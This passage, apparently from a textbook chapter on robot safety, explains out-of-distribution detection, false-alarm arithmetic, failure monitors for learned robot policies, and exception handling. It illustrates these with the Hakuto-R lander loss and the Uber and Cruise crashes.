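On the task with two arms, violations fell by only 34.9%, from 6,099 to 3,973. The monitor read only the first arm's position, so it could not detect when the second arm left the workspace. Qin and colleagues suggest two simple tests that would have exposed the original faults. Engineers can check that the declared limits permit a movement known to be good, and that the position the monitor receives matches the simulator's. These findings come from one team's diagnosis of its own simulated system, so they do not show how common such faults are.

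### Measuring how unusual a reading is

A statistical detector does not need a rule for each hazard. Suppose the cart's motors draw 4 amperes on ordinary trips, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The detector can score a new reading x as

score = |x − 4| / 0.5

If drag from water on the wheels raises the current to 5.5 amperes, the score is 3, which is unusual enough to attract attention even without a rule about water. But a new carpet might raise the current just as much, and the detector cannot distinguish water from carpet.

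*Out-of-distribution detection* checks whether a robot's new readings fit the pattern, or distribution, of readings in the data used to build the detector. The detector gives each new reading a score, and a high score means a bad fit. Practical detectors use many measurements at once, often the internal values of a neural network, and may measure the distance from a new set of values to the most similar stored examples. They can catch unusual combinations of values that would each be normal alone, such as a high motor current when a drawer is empty.

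The *threshold* is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A *miss* occurs when the robot is outside its envelope and no alarm sounds, and a *false alarm* occurs when the alarm sounds while the robot is inside its envelope. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the motor current follows a normal distribution, the detector flags about 0.3% of ordinary readings at a threshold of 3 and nearly 5% at a threshold of 2.

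Even a low false-alarm rate per reading can produce frequent false alarms, because a robot takes so many readings. A cart that checks itself ten times a second makes 3,000 checks on a five-minute trip. If each check had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, about 26% of trips would include at least one. Engineers therefore need to know the false-alarm rate for a whole trip. To lower it, they often require several high scores in a row before the alarm sounds.

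### Rare trouble and false alarms

Even a detector with impressive rates per trip can be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose one trip in 10,000 takes the cart outside its envelope, and that the detector catches 99% of these trips and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. Over a million trips, the counts are:

| | Outside the envelope | Inside the envelope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
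| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, which is just under 1%. In general, if b is the share of trips outside the envelope (the *base rate*), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

In a hospital where the cart makes 200 trips a day, the porter would get two false alarms a day and a real one about every fifty days. Catching every bad trip would barely change the share of correct alarms, which would then be 100 of 10,099. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would make about half the alarms correct.

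An alarm that is right 1% of the time is still informative, because it raises the chance of trouble from 0.01% to about 1%. That may justify a ten-second pause, but perhaps not a walk up from the basement. The share of alarms that are right also depends heavily on how often trips go wrong. If half of all trips did, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms. Tests in which a robot fails often can therefore make a detector look much more trustworthy than it would be on one that rarely fails.

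### When detection cannot be learned

More training data may not enable a robot to recognise unfamiliar conditions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can learn to detect kinds of input that were absent from its training data. Under the theory of probably approximately correct learning, a task is learnable if enough examples will, with high probability, bring a learner close to the best achievable result. The paper identifies a necessary condition for learning to detect such inputs and proves that this learning is impossible in several scenarios.

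Detection is difficult because the training data come from inside the envelope, while the detector's errors depend partly on what lies outside it. For example, if the cart's laser passes through a closed glass door, the readings may be identical to those for an open doorway. A detector that uses only those readings must give both the same score, so any threshold either misses the closed door or raises a false alarm at the open doorway. More trips through the doorway would not help, though a different sensor might.

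Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, since such detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learning, where the same number of examples must be enough for every case under consideration, from non-uniform learning, where the number may vary. Under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, several negative results become positive. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but detectors can still be useful. Anyone who claims a guarantee for a particular robot has to specify what kinds of unfamiliar conditions it covers.

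### Programs that check their own assumptions

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, November 2026) tested declared assumptions and statistical monitoring on the same failures. The tasks were playing three video games, running the right number of servers for a simulated online service, and compiling a daily report from several apps. None involved a robot, but the programs followed fixed rules with nobody watching, much as a programmed robot does.

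The study worked as follows:

1. AI coding agents wrote programs for the tasks and revised them until they scored well. In some versions, the instructions told the agents to state what each rule relied on and to add a check that ran at every step.
2. Each check could return "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict. An alarm sounded if a check had been contradicted at least three times and more often than it had been confirmed.
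3. The researchers froze the programs and changed the environment, keeping only changes under which they judged the task still possible. The agents had not seen these changes.
4. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half its original score. A detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the program's episodes.

The same records went to a rule that watched only the program's rate of success, and to a general monitor that had learned the usual range of each recorded quantity from 20 normal episodes. For programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the results were:

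| Task | Failures missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the success rule | Missed by the general monitor | General monitor's alarms when the program still worked after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (submarine game) | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (climbing game) | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Number of servers | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| Daily report | 89% | not available | 61% | 40% |
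| Craftax (survival game) | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

In the video game Seaquest, the player's submarine rescues divers. One program that played the game checked that the number of divers on board rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check never produced a result, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. The assumption behind the check was still true, but the program's stated assumptions didn't include that the submarine would keep reaching divers.

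When Cao and colleagues also used the records to compare each check's confirmation rate with its usual level, the Seaquest misses fell from 52% to 15%. An assumption check can therefore fail because it no longer applies, and a monitor that counts only contradictions will not detect this.

The instructions also made a large difference to how well the monitors worked. When the researchers told Codex that only a failed check would call it back, it wrote new Seaquest programs that missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% for new programs written without the warning. All 16 programs written with the warning checked that rescues kept happening within a set time. Three openly available models given the same warning for the daily report still missed between 84% and 100% of failures. When told to record everything, Codex wrote monitors that missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged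 episodes.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, and the 95% interval around the 52% runs from 32% to 71%. Craftax had only eight failures. The contrast between the methods is still useful because it shows that the general monitor reacts to harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

A success rule for the hospital cart would raise an alarm whenever no nurse opens the drawer within twenty minutes of dispatch. It would detect failures caused by a flood, a closed glass door and many problems nobody has imagined. But it works only if the cart can detect the delivery, and the alarm may come after the cart has stood in water for fifteen minutes.

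### Detectors for learned robot policies

A detector can give earlier warning if it uses the internal values of a learned policy. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers had noticed that when an attempt was going wrong, for example after a robot dropped a pot, the policy's internal values moved into the same region, even across different tasks. They ran such policies many times, labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and trained a small network to turn the internal values into a failure score.

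To set the threshold, they used *conformal prediction*. They recorded how the score developed during successful attempts and drew a curve high enough that only a chosen share of new successful attempts, such as 5%, should ever cross it. This limits false alarms over the whole attempt, however many readings it contains, but doesn't guarantee how many failures the robot will miss. The method also needs enough calibration data. Guaranteeing at most one false alarm in 10,000 successful attempts requires recording about that many.

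In simulation, the researchers measured how often each detector scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Averaged over four combinations of policy and test, the two versions of SAFE reached 81 to 82% on tasks used for training and 77 to 78% on new ones. The best detector based on distance from stored examples reached 81% and 74%, so SAFE's advantage was modest and mostly on new tasks.

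The guarantee about false alarms also assumes that new attempts resemble the ones used for calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't, by running policies on a physical robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. They measured failure detection by F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With a policy called π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while an alarm that sounded on every attempt would have scored 0.73.

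A permanent alarm scores well here because, judging by its score, about 58% of the attempts failed. It would be unusable in practice because it would also stop every successful attempt. The comparison is therefore harsh, but it shows how badly calibrated the detector had become. The gap was small with a second policy, at 0.75 against 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues then added altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data, which raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81. This improvement depends on designers choosing alterations that resemble what the robot will meet later.

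High detection rates reported elsewhere need the same caution. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, reports that a monitor called Sentinel caught over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and physical tests, but that figure leaves out false alarms. Sentinel combines a model that monitors the task with STAC, which checks whether the robot's successive planned actions agree. In the SAFE simulations, STAC alone averaged 65% on new tasks and only 48% with π0. These results don't contradict Sentinel's, because the simulations used different policies and only half of the system, but they show that a rate measured on one policy need not carry over to another.

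Some newer detectors give a reason for an alarm. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (November 2026), Ahmed, Nag and colleagues separated a policy's internal values into features and kept a feature's name only if it held up on fresh attempts. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the distance or started to close too soon. If the feature for "about to close" is active while the one for "near the bowl" is not, the system reports an early decision to close. On one policy, the named features ranked failures above successes 99.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the raw internal values, and gave half as many false alarms. This partly answers Clarke's objection that nobody can give reasons for a network's output, though the explanation can use only concepts on the researchers' list.

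A monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough for an intervention to help. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes judging monitors by whether intervening after the alarm can still save the task.

### Hakuto-R and the reading that was correct

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander because of a check meant to protect it, during the Hakuto-R 1 mission's landing attempt on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The company published its findings a month later in *ispace Announces Results of the HAKUTO-R Mission 1 Lunar Landing* (2023).

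The lander kept a running estimate of its altitude and also measured the altitude with a sensor. A filter in the software compared the two figures and rejected any measurement that was too far from the estimate. The engineers had included it so that the lander would stay stable if the sensor broke or gave a wrong value. On the company's account, the landing then went as follows:

1. On its way to the landing site, the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high, the rim of a crater. The ground fell away beneath it, and the measured altitude rose sharply, as it should have.
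2. The gap between measurement and estimate became larger than the engineers had expected. The software treated the reading as a sensor fault and shut out the sensor's altitude data from then on.
3. The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, in an upright position.
4. Its estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about 5 km above the surface.
5. It went on descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then, ispace believes, fell to the Moon.

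A fall from the full 5 km in lunar gravity would end at √(2 × 1.62 × 5,000), or about 127 metres per second.

The filter accepts a measurement m if |m − e| ≤ T, where e is the estimate and T the threshold. A gap above T shows only that m and e disagree, but the rule assumes that the measurement is at fault. That assumption is reasonable over flat ground with a good estimate, but it was wrong at the crater rim, where the sensor was working correctly. Once the software had shut out the sensor, the lander had no way to detect the error in its estimate, and even perfect readings could not correct it.

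ispace named a change of landing site as a major contributing factor in the loss of its Hakuto-R lander. It changed the site after the critical design review ended in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Ariane 5 was lost in a similar way, after a protective rule shut down healthy equipment on a flight path that the tests had not covered. The evidence for Hakuto-R is weaker because it comes from ispace's own analysis of flight data, and the company describes the software error as the most likely cause.

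*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that future robots should monitor whether their operating assumptions and safety conditions still apply. For a lander, this might mean a second check that treats a long run of steady, mutually consistent sensor readings as evidence that the estimate is wrong. That check would need a threshold too, and it would assume that broken sensors don't give steady readings, which is false for a sensor with a constant offset. It could still help, because the two checks would tend to fail in different circumstances. Engineers could also have looked for the error on the ground by running the filter in a simulation of the new route that included the 3 km cliff.

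## Exceptions nobody planned for

The Hakuto-R lander detected a gap between its two altitude figures and responded as its engineers had specified for a broken sensor. That response was wrong because the sensor was working. After a robot's software detects something unusual, it must still identify the kind of event and select a response, and either step can fail while every part of the machine works.

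### Faults, exceptions and combinations

A *fault* is a part or a piece of code that does not do what its specification requires, such as a laser scanner on the hospital cart that stops turning. An exception can arise even when everything works as specified. The designers may have written a handler for it, as they did for the bed in the corridor, or they may not have, as with the flood.

Designers may also plan for two events separately but overlook what happens when both occur at once. Suppose the cart is programmed to go to the ramp when the lift is broken, and to the lift when the ramp is closed. Each rule works well by itself, but if the lift is broken and the ramp is closed, the cart drives back and forth between them until its battery runs down. A spare laser scanner would protect the cart against a fault in the first one, but it would not help with the flood or the driving back and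 forth.

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues from the Weizmann Institute and IBM (2020) think that designers will never complete the list of exceptions, for several reasons. People will invent things after the robot goes on sale, and its owners may not install the updates that cover them. Developers skip some unlikely events to save time and money, and customers use robots in places the developers don't know. There are too many combinations of events to test. Attackers look for whatever the designers did not prepare for, so they may make a rare event common.

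### The steps of a handler

A *handler* is the part of a program that deals with an exception. It usually works in four steps:

1. It detects a departure from the normal procedure.
2. It classifies the event, for example as a blocked corridor.
3. It chooses the response that the designers assigned to that class, such as waiting a minute.
4. It returns to the normal procedure if the response worked, and otherwise stops or calls for help.

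In *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, Martin and Thielscher built a fairly general handler of this kind by turning Thielscher's theory of abnormalities into a working program. The program monitors each action. If the robot fails to move a block, or the move has an unexpected effect, the program searches a list of abnormalities for the most likely explanation, adds it to its description of the world and makes a new plan. It does this extra computation only when something goes wrong, so assuming by default that everything is normal takes much less computation.

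Each step can fail. If no sensor checks where the block landed, the search never starts. The search also usually covers only single-cause explanations, which Martin and Thielscher considered sufficient for their applications. If the gripper drops a block only when the block is heavy and the gripper pads are worn, no single cause explains the drop.

A correct classification can still lead to a harmful response. A cart that stops at once when it detects a fire alarm may stop in a fire doorway and hold the door open. A robot can also fail to return to normal operation, as Hakuto-R did when its software never resumed using the altitude sensor's readings.

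### What a clean record shows

A hospital might argue that its cart has completed thousands of trips without a failure, so any remaining exceptions must be too rare to matter. Some simple arithmetic shows how much a clean record supports. If each trip has the same independent chance p of failure, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

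If the cart's failure rate were higher than 3/n, it would complete n trips without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate. At 200 trips a day, the cart completes 10,000 trips in fifty days. If none of them fails, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so even fifty perfect days can't rule out an average of one failure about every 17 days.

The same arithmetic applies to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to a law firm's investigation released by Cruise (2024), the cars had driven over five million miles before one was involved in injuring a pedestrian. Just before that accident, the record was compatible with a rate as high as one such injury per 1.7 million miles. The fleet would have needed 300 million miles without such an injury to support a claim of less than one per 100 million miles.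 This calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, so strictly the count starts again whenever the software or the streets change.

A different calculation estimates how often something entirely new will happen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events seen

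Suppose the hospital has logged 10,000 unusual events on the cart's trips, and 900 kinds of event appear in the log only once. The estimate is 900 / 10,000, or 9%. Only the 900 events of these kinds lack another of their kind among the other 9,999, so 9% of the logged events would have been new if they had come last.

If the designers write a handler for each of those 900 kinds, the cart will cope better with repeats, but the next event will still have a 9% chance of being new. With twenty unusual events a day, the cart would meet something new nearly twice a day. The estimate does not measure how harmful the new events will be, and most may be trivial. It also depends on how finely the hospital sorts its events, since a log that treats a bed and a bed with a drip stand as separate kinds will contain more kinds seen once. Like the 3/n bound, it assumes that future events will come from the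 same mixture as past ones.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive called the pedestrian's injury an "extremely rare event" and an edge case, and that the company kept its other cars on the road. Even if this kind of accident is extremely rare, all the rare kinds taken together may not be. In the invented log, each of the 900 rare kinds made up 0.01% of the events, but together they made up 9%.

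### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the system's recorded data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software did, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the agency's conclusions.

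To predict how other road users would move, the software first gave each detected object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". Most labels came with a goal. For example, the software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

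Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but in the software's calculations she became a succession of new objects:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
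| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

None of these labels was "pedestrian". The NTSB attributed this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because Uber's design made no provision for jaywalkers, even though people cross roads this way every day. The failure was in classification, since the system reported no sensor failure and had detected her almost six seconds before the impact.

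At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and a second handler, for emergencies, took over. Uber had limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. When avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the employee took control. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

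After the second was up, the software would brake within its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it was designed to sound a warning and slow down gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. It sounded the warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Under Uber's limits on braking, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop. The software first detected the woman from about 110 metres away, but it did not identify an emergency until she was little more than 20 metres away. The emergency handler left any further action to the employee, who was looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

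After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber reported that, in a simulation with the crash data, the new software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This suggests that the sensors' limits did not cause the accident. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar event, because Uber ran it itself, on a case its engineers already knew.

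### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi with nobody on board was driving through a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian who was crossing against the signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse what followed, and Cruise published a partly redacted version with the law firm's report. Measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the sequence was:

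1. At −2.9 seconds, the Nissan struck her. It carried her on its bonnet and roof, then threw her into the Cruise car's lane at about −0.8 seconds.
2. By then the Cruise software was tracking her only intermittently. It detected that something occupied the space ahead and ordered braking at −0.25 seconds, but the car still hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and a front wheel ran over her.
3. At 1.78 seconds the car stopped.
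4. At 1.83 seconds it moved off again to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres and reached 7.7 miles per hour.
5. At 5.8 seconds, a mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggered another stop. The car came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

The car moved off because its software for handling collisions misclassified this one. The software's response depended partly on which side of the car an object had struck, which it inferred from where the laser sensors had tracked the object just before the impact. The pedestrian was so close that the sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a collision with the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but instead it ordered a stop in the outermost lane.

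The car was already in the outermost lane, which was an acceptable place to stop, but the software's map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. The car dragged the pedestrian only because this error coincided with the incorrect classification. With the correct classification, it would have made an emergency stop despite the map error.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman calls this *functional insufficiency*, the engineering term for when a system works as designed but cannot handle a situation it encounters.

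It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. The software's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only for conflicts with the car's own path. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had called for the brakes by −0.78 seconds, just as she fell into its lane. Exponent also concluded that the car may have been unable to avoid her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her two seconds earlier. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, though the redactions may hide an explanation. Koopman argues that the car had time to stop and criticises it for more than doubling its speed while she was crossing its lane.

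### Whether a fallback is safe by default

The Cruise car was trying to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. The standard that defines the term, published by the engineering society SAE International, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition does not require the remaining risk to be minimal. The standard is also explicitly not meant to set safety requirements.

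Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But this fallback is also an action, and it assumes that the way to the kerb is clear and that nobody is under the car. Cruise ranked the car's malfunctions in five levels, from a minor defect that could wait until the end of the day to a total loss of automated driving, which called for a quick stop in the lane. All five levels describe the car's condition, so they would not help the software detect that a car with no malfunction was in a place where it must not move.

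Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. He also thinks a brief wait for remote staff would be justified. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. If the car had waited, they could have looked at the scene before it moved.

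Waiting can also cause problems. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic in San Francisco and drawn heavy criticism, which Koopman suggests may have encouraged the company to get its cars out of the way quickly. Stopping can even be unsafe, for example when a cart blocks a bed on its way to the operating theatre. But when a car has just struck something it cannot identify, a few seconds of blocked traffic seem acceptable.

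The evidence about the accident comes mainly from investigators Cruise paid. Koopman relied on their reports too, and he advises readers to assume the reports present the company as favourably as possible. This makes Exponent's most damaging conclusion more credible. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

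### Brittleness and the people who hide it

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people and machines handle surprises, has argued since 1987 that automation has a general weakness he calls *brittleness*, a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. The Cruise car's behaviour fits this description, since it drove competently through the junction and within a few seconds was dragging someone along the road.

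The opposite of brittleness is *graceful extensibility*, the ability to adapt near and beyond a limit when something surprising happens. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, distinguishes it from recovering after a shock and from robustness, which means absorbing a wider range of disruptions. For example, a more robust hospital cart might have a sensor for water, while an extensible one might slow down as its readings became harder to interpret and call the porter while it still had room to turn around.

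In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods argues that every system needs this ability. Resources are finite, so every system has limits, and because the world keeps changing, events will regularly fall outside them. Better algorithms may move the limits but will not remove them. He cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the collapse of Texas's energy supply in 2021. Such examples make it plausible that brittleness is common, but they cannot establish the law he claims for all adaptive systems. It is also hard to say what would refute that law, since any system that collapses can be called brittle afterwards.

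Woods's claim about people is easier to test. He says systems are more brittle than their owners realise, but fail less often than they otherwise would because people in various roles quietly make up for the shortfalls. If he is right, failures should increase when those people leave. In the hospital, porters may mop up spills and prop the glass doors open without recording either. Ten thousand trips without a failure would then be evidence about the cart and the porters together, and the 3/n bound would no longer apply if the hospital cut the night shift.

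Koopman makes a similar point about Cruise, which he believes removed the human supervisors from its cars too early. He argues that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe accident shows that a person in the car may also fail to act.

### General responses to the unexpected

Designers who cannot write a handler for every event may still be able to write rules that cover events they have not thought of. Marron and colleagues propose abstract rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down" and "when sensing danger, get away". Separate definitions specify which sensor readings count as danger or as not understanding, and what each response means for a particular machine. For a vehicle on a motorway, slowing down may mean reducing speed, while a delivery robot in a factory can stop at once.

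They also suggest abilities that would help with many different surprises:

- A robot could investigate. If an unknown object blocks its way, it could compare a picture of the object with images online or push it gently, to find out whether it is only an empty box.
- It could keep track of its own history and notice when an action has repeatedly failed. This would stop the cart from driving endlessly between the lift and the ramp.
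- It could copy others. A car in an empty lane beside a long queue should probably join the queue, since the empty lane is likely to be blocked. During the 2011 tsunami in Japan, Marron and colleagues suggest, some drivers may have turned back only because the cars ahead did.
- It could have responsibilities as well as goals. A taxi that cannot finish a trip could then find its passenger another way to travel.

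The list came from discussions with scientists and engineers and from a workshop for students. Marron and colleagues call it preliminary, and they did not test whether robots with these abilities handle surprises better.

A serious objection to the abstract rules is that they seem to require the understanding that was missing in the first place. The Cruise software had a definite classification, a side collision, so a rule for events it did not understand would not have applied. Telling the car to get away from danger could have made matters worse, because the car injured the pedestrian further by moving. Correctly defining "danger" and "not understood" for every situation would already solve most of the problem.

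Marron and colleagues provide much of a reply to this objection, though they do not address it in quite this form. They define something as unexpected for a system that has no category for it or cannot match it to the right category while running. Detecting that no category fits is easier than working out what the thing is, and it may be enough for the robot to call a person. They also recommend recording an object's properties separately from its category, an idea from the information systems researchers Jeffrey Parsons and Yair Wand. A robot with no category for snakes could then still record that something is crawling, and where.

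The accident in Tempe supports this part of the reply. The software could have predicted that the woman would cross the car's path from her successive positions, which it had measured, without knowing whether she was a cyclist or a pedestrian. Uber later adopted this approach when it decided to keep earlier positions after a label changed. The repeated relabelling could also have served as a warning. A rule that slowed the car whenever an object ahead changed label three times in three seconds would have acted before the emergency began. It might also have slowed the car for many harmless bushes and signs, and the NTSB did not report how often labels changed on ordinary drives.

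In San Francisco, a crude general response to unexplained wheel movement did some good. The car stopped because of a mismatch between its wheels, although its software had detected the pedestrian's legs only briefly and never identified a person as the cause. Cruise's investigators estimated that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

None of this helps when a robot misclassifies something and has no conflicting evidence. Marron and colleagues recommend designing robots so that people can help even when the robot has not detected a problem. A passer-by should be able to warn a car of danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to stop it. When firefighters reached the Cruise car, they used its communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian. A stop button on the outside of the hospital cart would let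 someone in the corridor stop it before it reached water that its laser misses, but it would not help if the corridor were empty.

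## When the structure of the environment changes

Most exceptions are temporary. Once somebody has mopped the flooded corridor, the hospital cart's program works in the building again. Other changes last, and the robot has to work under the new conditions every day. Since the 1950s, engineers have built machines that adjust to lasting changes, often successfully, but they can adjust only what their designers allowed to vary.

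### Changed numbers and changed structure

Suppose a robot makes predictions with the model

y = f(x; p)

A model can be written as y = f(x, p), where y is the predicted quantity, x is the list of factors the model takes into account, p is its adjustable parameters, and f is the formula that combines them. Adaptation normally means re-estimating p from recent experience. This can correct for a *parametric change*, which affects only the values of p. A *structural change* alters f or the list x, so no value of p makes the model right again.

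A warehouse robot might predict its travel time by dividing the distance between two shelves by its speed, which it keeps updating. At 2 metres per second, a 100-metre trip takes 50 seconds. If worn wheels slow the robot to 1.6 metres per second, the trip takes 62.5 seconds, and the robot soon predicts the new time because it updates its speed.

Now the manager makes one aisle one-way. The outward trip still takes 50 seconds, but the return needs a detour and takes 150. With only one speed in its formula, the robot must predict the same time T in both directions. If it makes equally many trips each way, its average squared error is

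½[(T − 50)² + (T − 150)²] = (T − 100)² + 2,500

The error is smallest when T is 100 seconds, which corresponds to a speed of 1 metre per second, but the robot is still wrong by 50 seconds on every trip. More data will not reduce this error, because it does not depend on the number of trips. Faster updating makes it worse. If the robot goes back and forth and relies only on its latest trip, it will predict 50 seconds when the next trip takes 150, and 150 when it takes 50, so it will be wrong by 100 seconds each time.

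The fix is to add direction to the list x and keep a separate speed for each direction. One trip each way is then enough to correct both predictions. This is crude because the robot never travels at the 0.67 metres per second that the model now gives for the return, so the figure will be wrong for any trip with a longer or shorter detour. The length of the actual route would be a better factor than direction.

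If the designers had included a speed for each direction from the start, the one-way rule would have been a parametric change. Whether a change is structural therefore depends on the model as well as the world. Designers can make more changes parametric by adding parameters, but each one needs data. A warehouse with 200 aisles would need 400 speeds, and the robot would have to visit every aisle in both directions before it could estimate them all.

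### What shifts, and how fast

Statisticians classify changes by what happens to the data. In a *covariate shift*, some inputs become more or less common, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In a *concept shift*, the same input leads to a different outcome.

| Change in the warehouse | Kind of shift | Is a new speed enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders come from more distant shelves | Covariate | The old speed still works, if the formula holds for long trips |
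| A rougher floor slows every trip by a fifth | Concept | Yes |
| An aisle becomes one-way | Concept | No |

A concept shift may be parametric or structural. A covariate shift can also cause trouble by taking the robot into conditions where the formula was never accurate. If the model omits a factor, a covariate shift can look like a concept shift. Suppose the robot starts to carry heavier loads, which slow it down, but its model ignores load. The same distance now takes longer, so the relation between distance and time seems to have changed, even though the relation between load, distance and time has not.

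How much past data a robot should use also depends on how fast its environment changes. After a sudden change, old data are misleading, and the robot should discard them quickly. During slow drift, any average of past trip times lags behind the current one. If wear adds 0.1 seconds to each successive trip, an average of the last 100 trips is about 5 seconds too low for the next trip, while an average of the last 10 is only about half a second too low. But the shorter average is less steady. If trip times vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, its random error is about 3 seconds, compared with about 1 second for the longer average. Designers have to choose how many trips to average before they know how fast the warehouse will change.

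### Changes in the mission and the people

A change can also start with the task or with the people who run the robot. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, lists five things that may differ from the routine:

- the robot itself, for example after a software update or the addition of a sensor
- the mission, meaning its objective or its set of tasks
- the robot's work envelope, which is the physical environment where it performs the mission
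- the humans, if new people join, roles change or skills get rusty
- the humans' own work envelope, for example if they have to wear gas masks.

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, has flown small drones at disasters. On her team's first night at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in May 2018, several of these changes happened at once. The drone had a new thermal camera, the landing zone was small and surrounded by hard-to-see power lines, the pilot had not flown that model for over a month, and the crew worked in the dark beside deafening explosions. Interference with the compass then made the drone change direction at random, but the pilot still completed the mission.

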